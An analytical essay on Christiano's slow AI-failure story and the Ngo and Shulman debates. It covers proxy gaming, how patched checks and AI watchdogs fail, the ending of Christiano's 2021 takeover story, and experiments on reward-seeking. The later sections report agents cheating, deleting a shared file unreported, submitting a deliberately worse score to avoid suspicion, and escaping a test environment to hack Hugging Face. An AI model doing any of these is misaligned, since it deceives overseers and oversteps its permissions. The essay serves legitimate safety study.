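The story could therefore happen even if some people understand crime, as long as the people making the choice don't. Asking the systems to explain themselves would help a great deal if people could check the explanations. If people can only report whether an explanation satisfied them, they are again judging the systems by something easy to measure. The persuasion experiments showed that this feeling can be a poor guide to accuracy.

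Christiano's reply answers the part of Ngo's objection about who is doing the trial and error. It doesn't settle whether a system that people chose for its scores might still learn to do what they meant. Christiano accepted that this could happen, and that it would be one way to solve the alignment problem.

### Getting worse and falling behind

"Human understanding declines" could mean that people understand less than they used to, or that their understanding counts for less even if it stays the same or grows. Christiano mainly meant the second. In *What failure looks like* he writes that human reasoning will become "weaker and weaker compared to new forms of reasoning", and the comparison is easy to miss. One early reader took Part I to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, and expected AI to improve it. Ngo made a similar point, listing likely benefits including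 better search engines, automatic translation and more information for policymakers.

Christiano told Ngo that he didn't disagree with this at all, and that people might benefit enormously. His concern was that human decisions about where to go are currently "basically the only game in town" for steering the future, but automated reasoners will join in and benefit from the same tools.

A toy calculation shows how both men could be right about human reasoning. If human reasoning contributes 10 units to deciding where society goes and automated reasoning contributes 1, the human share is 91%. If people then reason twice as well, contributing 20 units, while automated reasoning grows to 100, the human share falls to 17%.

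People can do a smaller share of the reasoning and still get what they want, as the owner of a growing firm may when she does less and less of its thinking. Ngo said he would have had the same complaint about an essay from a few centuries ago warning that human physical power would lose out to inhuman physical power. Engines did overtake muscles, but people still decided what to do with the engines. Christiano answered that if people can use physical power for some long-term goals, they can use it for others too, whereas automated reasoning may be easier to apply to certain goals, such as those that resemble what developers trained it to pursue. If he is right, the harm from relative decline depends on a failure of intent alignment. It would hardly matter that people supplied only 20 units of reasoning if the 100 automated units were all trying to do what people wanted.

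Most of the eight steps do not require human ability to decline. Steps 1 and 2 are about machine learning helping more with one kind of goal than another. Step 3 is about how human reasoning compares with its new rivals. In step 5, people judge well enough to recognise and correct the faults in their proxies. In step 6, people turn to automated repair because the system has become too complex to repair by thinking about it, which can happen even if their abilities stay the same. Step 8, like the calculation, is about the human share of influence over the future.

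Only some of the examples in step 4 require an absolute decline in people's understanding of outcomes. A corporation can profit from extortion while its victims know exactly what is happening to them. But investors whose advisers convince them that their money has done good are worse judges of their own affairs than they were before, and so are citizens with a false sense of security. They may reason as well as ever, but the information that reaches them is worse.

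Whether step 7 requires people to judge worse than they do today depends on how bad things have become. Christiano expects no agreed moment of alarm because wealth will be rising and the damage will resemble ordinary lobbying, and neither reason requires worse judgment. Clarke compares this with the present disagreement over whether capitalism is good in the long run, which thoughtful people have not settled. Clarke also expects the optimists to have an advantage, because it is easier to argue from clear measurements, and the AI systems will be improving those measurements. People with only a vague sense that the world could be better will have nothing comparable to cite. This explains how people might fail to agree about gradual and debatable losses, but not how they could miss a plain disaster. To miss one, they would have to be much worse at judging than they are now, so the objection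 that people would notice is strongest in that case.

Christiano has described two ways people could fail more completely to understand outcomes. In his 2019 exchange with Carl Shulman, he expected that videos of the world would still look fine to people after things had gone badly wrong, and that seeing the deeper problem would require engaging with facts too complicated for people to comprehend. Here too, people fall behind as the task gets harder, without becoming less capable themselves. With Ngo, he raised the more extreme possibility that everything might look fine because people had permanently lost the ability to perceive the real world or act in it effectively, especially away from Earth. That would be an absolute decline, but he placed it after a period of explosive growth, when he thought the important decisions would already have been made.

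Clarke adds a kind of absolute decline that Christiano doesn't mention. If AI systems do the work of most doctors, lawyers and managers, society will probably save money by closing many of the schools that train people for those jobs. Clarke cites the spread of farming as a precedent. After some generations, farming communities had probably lost some of the skills needed to live by hunting and gathering, and they had too many people to feed that way in any case. This deskilling would weaken people's understanding of means and of the system, and would make it harder to take the work back. It would weaken their understanding of outcomes less, because a town with no human doctors could still tell that more of its people were dying.

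### Is the story about understanding or steering?

In his July 2020 summary of the essay and its comments, Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, put understanding at the centre of the slow failure. In his version, people increasingly fail to understand how their AI systems work "and subsequently what is happening in society". All the figures look excellent, with economic output rising quickly, crime down and people approving of Congress. In reality crime continues and people's lives are miserable, but they believe the figures and may no longer have any independent way to check them.

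Christiano's central claim in Part I is instead that he expects powerful optimisation for easily measured goals to replace human intentions in determining society's direction. He also writes that people really will be getting richer for a while, whereas in Pace's version they only believe they are fortunate. Pace did include the loss of human control, calling this half of the story "Failure by loss of control", and he warned that he had probably made the most errors where he tried to be more concrete than the original. Some of Christiano's examples, such as the deceived investors and the laws that weaken people's perception, give Pace's reading some support, but Pace turned a feature of those examples into the mechanism of the whole story.

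The weak point in Pace's version is the word "subsequently", because people who don't understand a machine can still know what is happening in society. For example, a city can count its murders even if nobody there can explain its patrol software. For Pace's conclusion to follow, the AI systems would also have to corrupt the count, or the world would have to become too complicated for the count to mean much.

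Pace's version depends on people becoming worse at judging outcomes, so it fails if they can still see when life is getting worse. Christiano's claim about steering could still be true in that case. Residents might know that the police were bullying them and hiding the evidence, but not understand the system well enough to correct it, or no longer have enough power to try.

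## How attempts to repair the measures stop working

People often correct bad measures. If a police force lowers its crime figures by turning victims away, a journalist may find out, and the city can then count crime in another way or forbid the practice. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while even after AI systems have taken over much of the work (step 5). In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, too, regular updates could stop an incomplete proxy from doing serious harm. But to make these updates, people have to notice that the measure no longer reflects its purpose, work out how the system is raising it, and think of a change that doesn't just give the system another way to raise it without serving that purpose. Step 6 is the claim that people eventually can't do this.

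### The crime report form

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system whose job is to reduce crime rates. The system makes the crime report form longer, so fewer people fill it in and reported crime falls. People quickly realise what it is doing and patch it. Hobson thought the system would have to be caught and patched many times before it found a method people wouldn't notice.

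In one possible sequence, the city limits the length of the form, and the system moves the form to a website that barely works on a phone. A newspaper tries the website and reports the problem, and the city bans such websites too. Next the system classifies stolen bicycles as lost property, until an audit finds the misclassified reports. Finally it sends patrols late to the streets where people give up calling after one bad experience. People there stop reporting crimes, but every record is accurate and nobody complains.

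The city has removed every bad method that anyone noticed, so the remaining methods either prevent crime or hide it undetected. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, because each patch removes one method but leaves the reward for finding another.

Hobson himself found the example reassuring. He argued that a system could get away with only a small and complicated subset of harmful methods, so one that learns by trial and error would try many obvious ones first. He gave the case of traffic lights that learn to send drivers round in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. If such a system hadn't been designed to avoid crashes, it would have to cause several that were clearly its fault before it learned to cause only those that would be blamed on someone else. By then the city would probably have switched it off or rebuilt it. Failures like these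 would make people mistrustful and slow the technology's spread. Hobson expected the remaining mismatch to be fairly minor, and no worse than modern capitalism.

His argument is strong. Suppose, for example, that one harmful method in 1,000 escapes notice. A system that tries harmful methods in public, in random order, would cause an average of 999 exposed failures before finding a hidden one, and no city would tolerate that many.

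However, Hobson was assuming systems only a little better than those of 2019, which learn to avoid a mistake only by making it. Christiano had in mind systems that understand the world in detail. Such a system could go through the thousand methods in its own predictions, discard those that a newspaper would expose, and never try them. What matters then is whether a hidden method exists at all. If n harmful methods beat honest police work on the measure, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one escapes is

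1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That is about 10% for 100 methods, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.9% for 10,000. This rarity protects people from a clumsy system but does little against one that can search through many methods without acting on them.

If repairs work, they could also remove the warnings Hobson was counting on. In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries that a society good at stopping small failures might get no "medium-sized warning shots at all". Still, he expected repairs to keep working for a long time against the crudest tampering. He told Carl Shulman that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise, and that this defence would break down only "quite late".

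### Checks that stay out of the score

Patching can still help. Suppose a city has 1,000 candidate systems that lower reported crime equally well, of which 100 prevent crime and 900 suppress reports. Inspectors recognise 95% of the suppressors, and the city rejects those. That leaves 100 systems that prevent crime and 45 that suppress reports, so a system chosen at random now has a 69% chance of preventing crime, up from 10%. But the inspectors find nothing wrong with any of the remaining systems, although 31% of them are bad, so the city has a much worse idea of how many faults remain. If it then chooses the highest-scoring system, the chance that the system prevents crime may be below 69%, since suppressing a report is usually easier than preventing a burglary.

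One remedy is to keep some checks out of the selection process. The city could pay a separate organisation to survey victims every year, and never use the answers to train, reward or patch the system. The surviving bad methods were selected because they lowered reports and avoided complaints, not because they fooled the survey, so the survey has a fair chance of exposing them. Teachers keep exam questions out of practice papers for much the same reason.

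If the city responds to what it finds by adding the survey to the score, the system gains by changing people's answers, and the city needs a new check. The city could instead scrap the system and build one with a different design. That uses the survey for a single yes-or-no decision, which puts far less pressure on it than millions of training updates would. Ngo thinks this slower kind of evidence gives people a good deal of protection. But if the city scrapped fifty systems in a row and kept the first to pass, it would be selecting for systems that fool the survey. A capable system might also work out that the survey exists and plan for it without any training on the results.

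The city could also add more checks. Safety researchers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the layers fail independently or share their failures. Three checks that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 0.1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they all miss the same faults. Patching makes shared failures more likely, because the remaining faults are the ones every existing check has missed.

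### Handing over the repairs

So far, people have made the repairs themselves. Step 6 begins when there is too much for them to understand. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that people who put an AI system to work today often have to understand it quite well. He expects AI to take over that job too, both learning about a field and fitting AI to it. Nobody would then gain that understanding by installing the system. The systems also affect one another. A police force with 40 of them, for patrols, emergency calls, records, budgets and so on, has 780 pairs that might interact, and patching one system can change what several others do.

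People who can't design a better measure can still search for one. John Maxwell, another reader, suggested trying many measurements and finding out which generalises best. Suppose the police force's software generates 10,000 candidate measures of crime and keeps whichever best predicts how safe residents say they feel five years later. This would improve on counting reports, because most tricks come to light within five years. But residents' answers are also easy to measure, and a trick that stays hidden for six years will still pass. In this sense the higher-level process still pursues an easily measured objective, as Christiano says, "potentially over longer timescales".

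Such a search might lead to a good outcome. Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that human values might themselves be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world. If so, proxies with a rich enough structure could represent what people care about. He said he didn't know, and that the proxies might stop representing people's values as the systems grew.

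### The 2021 story

Two years after the essay, Christiano gave a much fuller account of this stage in *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story* (Christiano, 2021). Outer alignment is the problem of giving AI systems a goal that matches what people want. The systems in the story learn the goal their developers trained them on, and keep trying to make things look good to people who have AI to help them judge. Christiano did not think this was the most likely course of events. He made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

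| Stage | What AI systems do | What people can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Early boom | Run factories and shipping, invest money, help to write code and design robots | Most decisions, because they still make sense to people |
| Judgment by results | Design factories, weapons and other AI systems for reasons people can't follow | Whether shareholders get paid, products sell and cities survive war games |
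| Automated oversight | Audit companies, watch cameras, trace drone attacks, help enforce treaties | Whether anyone is being hurt, and whether the country is falling behind |
| Breakdown | Build and maintain the sensors and communications that carry all reports | Nothing that doesn't depend on another AI system |

The early mistakes are easy to recognise. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results when it earned no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the messages coming out of it. People respond sensibly. They penalise the adviser once the fraud comes to light, use the corrected accounts, and check the city by satellite. Then they audit the auditors and make sure that if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will record it. When criminals'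 drones threaten to steal and kidnap, new rules make attacks easier to trace, and every AI system learns to avoid the penalties. Hardly anyone understands the rules, but people can see that they are safe.

The repairs in this story are good and last for years, but an adviser that loses reward whenever a fraud is discovered has reason to avoid only the frauds that will be discovered. It can do that either by investing honestly or by concealing a fraud perfectly.

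The last check is the watchdogs, AI systems that look for danger. At first they can explain why a development should worry people, and people act on the explanation. Later, people can't distinguish true warnings from false ones. Ordinary auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way that people would understand. Because the sceptical auditors raise an alarm about every factory, safe or dangerous, an inspector has no reason to suspect one factory more than another. An inspector who takes a factory apart and follows a component along the supply chain may still not know what the component is for.

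The story ends violently, with machines disabling the sensors, seizing the data centres, replacing the training data with "images of optimal news forever", and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano had told Ngo a few months earlier that the slow failure might well become abrupt, unless people were too disorganised to fight back.

A reader asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that it could if people could follow the evidence. The plan therefore must not look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch in it. It might depend on machines whose behaviour people can't work out and don't have the resources to simulate. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view. He thought it more likely that AI systems would have had time to solve alignment before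 things became so incomprehensible.

That is a substantial concession. The 2021 story provides the worked example that step 6 lacked, and it shows convincingly how people could come to judge everything by results. But it assumes, without arguing for it, the large step from plans that are hard to check to plans that nobody can check even with a rival AI system pointing out the flaws. Another reader remarked that if "complex financial product" replaced "AI", the story would read about the same, as an account of the years before the 2008 crisis. People then also kept buying things they knew they didn't understand while they were profitable, but the losses were impossible to miss when they came.

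### Who would choose the measurable goals?

Ngo doubted that the higher-level process would behave as Christiano says. He thought an automated economy might be easier to understand than today's, in which planners can't see many of the most important variables, because people would have far more measurements and better tools for analysing them. He also couldn't see who would push society towards measurable goals. Politicians hardly do it now, and Ngo wished they would try harder to raise economic output or cut carbon in the atmosphere. And he saw no reason why millions of systems pursuing millions of simple goals should all push in one direction, when they could mostly cancel each other out.

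Christiano replied that nobody has to choose. Firms, governments and individuals have a mixture of goals, some easier to measure than others. Those with measurable goals do better and so come to control a growing share of resources.

How quickly organisations with measurable goals gain a larger share of resources depends on how much faster they grow than the rest. Suppose they start with 10% of all resources. If they grow by 5% a year and the rest by 3%, they need about 114 years to reach half. If AI raises their growth to 20% and the rest stay at 3%, they need about 14. Christiano told Ngo that he was assuming only that measurable goals would become easier to pursue, not that competition would increase. In this example, that assumption amounts to a wider gap between the two growth rates.

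Ngo answered that organisations with measurable goals win only where success depends on somebody watching the metrics, and lose where it depends on reality. He argued that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that looks for sustainable growth, and that a firm that does everything to keep its customers this month will lose them in the long run. He accepted that there would be a problem if organisations depended on the favour of politicians who looked only at simple figures, but he thought politicians were under only weak pressure to do so.

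Christiano replied that long-run profit and survival are also easy to measure, and that firms benefit from how smoothly their short-term figures lead on to them. This seems right about firms, and it answers Ngo's two examples. But it also changes the claim, since a firm that survives for fifty years by making things people want has pursued a measurable goal without doing harm. The story now works only if firms find it more profitable to manipulate customers and regulators than to serve them, which depends on how well courts, competitors and customers restrain them.

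Whether the systems' efforts would cancel out depends on what they disagree about. Christiano said in the discussion of his 2021 story that the AI systems in it fight each other all the time, much as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King would compete for customers. But two marketing systems that disagree about which burger people should buy can both lose from a law against manipulative advertising. In a large group, even a small shared interest can outweigh the disagreements. If a million systems each push a reform one unit forwards or backwards at random, the pushes mostly cancel and leave a net force of around 1,000 units. If each system also leans against the reform by an average of 1% of a unit, the leans add up to 10,000 units.

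This is the most plausible reading of Christiano's claim that the "collective optimization of millions of optimizers" would oppose any large repair. The systems could oppose it without conspiring, because a reform that changes how society scores them all threatens them all. Small patches meet less resistance. A ban on long crime report forms, for example, affects only the systems that use them. However, some systems would gain from reform, including any whose reward comes from exposing the others, so the systems' shared bias could be close to zero or even favour the reformers, and nobody has measured anything like it.

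### Could AI do the repairs?

Shulman doubted that the world could stay in a middle state, which bears directly on step 6. He expected people with fairly well aligned AI to use it to improve other AI systems and to undo much of the existing damage, such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. The only mixed outcome he could imagine was one where AI systems had taken over some countries, such as the United States and China, while those in others, such as Japan, remained under human control.

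A comment on *What failure looks like* answers this. The commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment, so the plan is most likely to work if the systems produce solutions that people can check. But if people could check the solutions, SoerenMind argued, they would find it relatively easy to supervise AI in the first place, and there would be much less to worry about.

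SoerenMind also described a more hopeful possibility. If people can build a system that is somewhat smarter than they are and somewhat aligned, they can use it to help build the next one, and so on, as long as alignment improves along with intelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a later version of this plan, in which developers first train AI agents to be about as capable as people on narrow tasks under close supervision, until they have a replacement for human researchers that they can trust with wide powers. They then direct these agents to solve the remaining problems of aligning far more capable AI. The plan depends on the first system being trustworthy, and on whether good behaviour in narrow, supervised work carries over to unsupervised work.

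Christiano's own answer is mostly that time may run out. In the 2021 story, researchers use AI to work on alignment, but it isn't enough. He told Ngo that people could keep working on the problem without solving it, either because it is very hard or because they spend a billion dollars a year on irrelevant research. By the time they try to replace their existing AI systems, they may be unable to.

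SoerenMind moves too quickly from checking solutions to supervising everything. A city can't review every decision its patrol software makes in a day, but it could give a hundred experts a year to examine one proposal for training the software differently. Shulman's route therefore remains open even where ordinary supervision has failed, provided that the repairs are few and the experts can recognise a bad one. The city would also have to limit how many proposals it considers. If it asks its AI systems for a thousand and adopts the one the experts find most convincing, it is selecting for whatever convinces experts. It would do better to ask for a handful, and to test its experts by including some proposals with deliberate faults.

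## Whether AI systems learn the task or the score

A police system that files stolen bicycles as lost property is trying to lower the number of recorded thefts. But a system clever enough to hide crime would also understand that the city wants less crime, and training might have taught it to pursue that goal instead. The city would then have little misreporting to correct. Christiano's story therefore depends on AI systems that keep pursuing what people measure even when they know that people want something else.

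Training alone doesn't determine whether an AI system learns the task or the score, because several different goals could produce the same high scores. Christiano and Richard Ngo discussed three possible results of training in their 2021 exchange, and the police example shows how the results differ.

| What the system ends up pursuing | What it does if it can hide burglaries without anyone noticing | How it does in training |
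|---|---|---|
| The instructions as people meant them | Leaves the records alone | Well, but it loses points wherever the rater makes a mistake |
| Whatever the rater would score highly | Hides the burglaries | Best of all, because it also profits from the rater's mistakes |
| Some unrelated goal | Whatever serves that goal | Well, if it sees that good scores keep it in use |

### The misreading about narrow systems

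When Ngo first criticised the slow-failure story in January 2021, he took it to be about narrow systems, which do one kind of job and have no plans of their own. He thought such systems couldn't cause the harms the story describes. A company's system would have to learn which kinds of extortion lead to an arrest, but the arrest might come months later, too late to be much use as a training signal. A police system would have to stop surveys and academic studies from revealing its failures while people were trying to expose them. A system would need to reason about many unmeasured things, roughly as well as a person can, to optimise a measure that far against creative opponents.

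Ngo argued that a system with such general abilities could also learn a vague goal, as people do in an unfamiliar job. So narrow systems would be too weak to cause the catastrophe, and general systems would have no particular need for easily measured goals. If general systems learned the wrong goals anyway and deceived people about it, Ngo saw this as the familiar worry about misaligned agents seeking power, not a separate danger.

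Christiano replied that he "didn't mean to make any distinction of this kind" and had said nothing about narrowness or agency. He was agnostic about whether the systems would pursue the measured goals or unrelated values that happened to arise in training, and he expected some complicated mixture. Ngo asked why, in that case, Part I was titled "You get what you measure". Christiano answered that Part I covers the cases where people get what they measure, and Part II covers the cases where they don't.

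Ngo also asked about Facebook's newsfeed, which he thought steered society towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano said it did so roughly as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. Polarisation happens to follow from what the newsfeed does, and a technically better newsfeed would not be better at polarising people. Christiano was worried about systems that choose actions for their long-term results, because their steering gets stronger as the technology improves. This rules out some evidence that people often cite for the slow-failure story. The harms of today's recommendation algorithms may be serious, but most are side effects, which don't automatically grow with capability.

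Ngo then added a note to his post saying that he no longer fully endorsed that section, and told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument as he now understood it. But he still wanted to know why a system that could learn what people mean would learn something else.

### From short tasks to long ones

Ngo's doubt was partly about how long tasks take. Developers can score a ten-minute task thousands of times a day, but they must wait a year to score an attempt at a one-year task. Reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so Ngo didn't expect a motive learned on the short task to carry over to the long one in any recognisable form.

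Christiano thought there were many ways in which a system trained on tasks of up to 100 days could learn to plan for 10,000:

- It could spend today acquiring money and other flexible kinds of influence, and leave the rest of the plan to tomorrow.
- It could chain short predictions together to make a long one.
- It could work out by deduction which actions are good over the longer period.
- It could plan in larger units. A system that has learned to group hours into days and days into weeks might go on to months and years.

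Developers could also lengthen the training tasks gradually, which would weed out ways of thinking that work only on short ones. Christiano pointed out that going from one second to one month multiplies the length by more than a million, and going from one month to two years multiplies it by only another 24. He also thought people would have a strong incentive to make this work, because useful tasks usually involve preparing for the future. He considered Ngo's view that long-run results would be too expensive to train on about as likely to be right as wrong.

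All four of the listed routes allow the system to keep its goal and change only how long it pursues that goal. If it has learned to lower reported crime for a month, it will probably lower reported crime for ten years. Ngo pointed out that a good goal could carry over in the same way, and Christiano accepted this. Both therefore see long-term planning as plausible, and their dispute is about which goal the system learned on the short tasks.

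### Instructions or ratings

Ngo expected developers to train AI systems on a very wide range of instructions. He thought that enough examples could specify the idea of following instructions reasonably well, whereas developers could never collect enough to specify a motive like reducing reports of crime. He also pointed out that a system reads instructions and talks to people about what they want while it learns, but needn't see its reward. It might not even have a concept of reward, just as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. And for most of training it would be bad at fooling people, so doing what they asked would be the obvious way to succeed.

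Christiano thought a very natural version of "follow instructions" was "do things that the instruction-giver would rate highly". That version fits the training data better, because the data include the rater's mistakes. If a rater misjudges two tasks in every hundred, giving full marks to failures that look like successes, a system that follows instructions honestly will score 98, and one that aims at the rating can score 100. Ngo acknowledged that looking good would score higher wherever it conflicted with following instructions, but he hoped the system's core motives would have formed before such conflicts arose. Christiano said models were already responding to quirks of the labelling process. He also read the evolutionary analogy differently. People want children even in unfamiliar circumstances and care about their legacy, and both desires look a lot like extensions of fitness, though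 people also want plenty of random things.

Christiano argued that a system aiming at high ratings will look good when people evaluate it, and so will a system with an unrelated goal that understands what the evaluation is for. Developers therefore can't simply try ten training methods and keep the one that produces the right motive. He asked Ngo to imagine a much easier situation, in which developers train a system on human judgments made after one week, check it with judgments made after one year, and care about judgments made after a hundred years. Even then, he saw a significant chance that the system would do well for a year and then go wrong. Ngo answered that the slower evaluation would be hard to game, and that a system used for separate tasks would have to be very misaligned to deceive people systematically.

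Their views were closer than this may suggest. Christiano said he often argued the optimistic side, that people who really tried would have at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting a good generalisation such as friendliness. He was also happy to argue that the chance was at most 50% or 75%. One of his best comparisons was breeding animals for helpfulness, which he thought plausible but challenging. He agreed with Ngo that this question was critical to what happens and that *What failure looks like* had not really explored it.

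### An experiment on what models aim at

In 2021 there was little evidence on this question except analogies. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, tested it directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking if it bases its behaviour on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the process that scores its work. Such a model's behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

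The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain programming style and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If one copy then used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs when the grader supposedly liked them, and the other in 30% when users supposedly did, the gap of 50 percentage points would show how far the model sided with the grader. (The researchers converted most such gaps to log-odds, so that they could compare habits that were rare to begin with and habits that were common.)

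In early trials, models that learned about only one party's taste tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model could follow the grader while honestly trying to please users. The researchers therefore had to give the grader a taste that conflicted with another party's. They also tested the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

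They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run for capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other. In another test, the model had explicitly promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

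| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader favoured. The late snapshot mostly did what it predicted would score well, and its written reasoning often made this explicit. Training to cheat on tests had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat.

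These results support Christiano more than Ngo. Ngo was right that a model might care less about its grader early in training, but he hoped its early motives would last, and in this run they didn't. But the researchers studied models without safety training, mostly on programming tasks, where developers apply a lot of reinforcement learning and it is unusually clear what will score well. The late snapshot also kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader would reward honesty. A reward-seeking model can behave very well when its grader judges correctly, so the danger comes from the grader's mistakes.

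The experiment also can't distinguish Christiano's two bad outcomes, much as he predicted, because a model that pursues high scores for their own sake and one that pursues them to protect some other goal will both follow the grader. His point about testing holds up too. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as examples, a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. This is why they planted the beliefs through training and didn't just state them in the prompt.

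The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. There is also evidence that good motives can spread. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in realistic scenarios, improved a model on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced this on a small open model, including in areas the training hadn't covered, but got much weaker results on other models. This is roughly the generalisation that Ngo hoped for, but it isn't decisive, because a model that had learned what graders of alignment tests reward would also improve.

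### Why training might spread reward-seeking

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward o3 for thinking about its grader. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers explain how such a trait can spread anyway, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait after one round of selection is

Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the level of the trait in each case, w is how strongly selection favours that case, and w̄ is the average of w. The trait grows if it tends to occur together with success, whether or not it causes the success. The researchers trained a small artificial system whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions, and gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, although the reward took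 no account of it. If no action had the trait at the start, training could not change how common it was.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers from four organisations developed a related framework that breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures behind it. They tested it on several training set-ups and models, and hope it will let people measure pressures that they have mostly just argued about. *Physics of RL*, a post about a simple mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

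A small calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose each round of practice multiplies a successful strategy's share, relative to everything else, by 1.1. A trick that works on only one kind of task starts out in one attempt in 100, while thinking about the grader, which works on every task, starts out in one in a million. After 200 rounds on the trick's kind of task, the trick is still 10,000 times as common. If developers split the 200 rounds evenly between two kinds of task, the trick gets only 100 rounds of practice, while thinking about the grader still gets 200. The extra 100 rounds multiply its share by about 13,800, so it overtakes the trick. With four kinds of task, it ends up about 160 times as common as the trick.

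But doing what the instructions mean also works on every kind of task. Variety favors both general strategies over local tricks, so the same calculation gives some support to Ngo, who expected a wide range of instructions to teach a general motive to follow them. Which of the two general strategies becomes more common depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader makes mistakes. If those mistakes give reward-seeking an advantage of 1% per round, it takes about 1,400 rounds to catch up from one in a million. If better grading cuts the advantage to 0.1%, catching up takes about 13,800 rounds. In this toy model, better grading delays reward-seeking but doesn't stop it unless it removes the advantage entirely.

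### How often agents cheat

Reward-seeking is a motive, so people can observe it only indirectly, but they can count cheating more easily. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists some common forms of cheating, such as writing a program that contains the answers to the test cases, training a model on the test used to grade it, and playing down problems.

Gray Swan, a security company, publishes a record of its tests on AI models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The measure covers 20 models and averages their cheating rates over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

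Cheating rates differ greatly between models. According to Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

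A range this wide counts against the view that reinforcement learning inevitably produces models that cheat. Rates also seem to be changing quickly. Højmark and colleagues mention that the evaluation group METR had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs, although the two groups used different tests. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating that testers know how to recognise.

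Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them directly, which makes its results more informative than a company's own tests. But it is harder to tell why a model has a low cheating rate. The model could avoid cheating because it cares about the task, or because it has learned which kinds of cheating people catch. In one case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", so a test that looked only for suspiciously good results would have missed the cheating.

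Asking the models doesn't settle the question either. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for rule-breaking in its cybersecurity tests. It had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when the testers asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They may have misunderstood the rules or given the answer that made them look best.

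### From high scores to power

InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. They gained access that nobody had given them to get a better score. Cheating on a test is far from taking control of society, but this incident shows how the two could connect.

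Christiano described the general pattern in 2021. A system that aims at high ratings could be aiming at the number used in training, the record that number comes from, or the cameras and other sensors that produce the record. Controlling more of the world around it would help the system secure any of these. In the limit, he said, the system seeks as much influence as possible, and the slow failure gradually becomes the fast one.

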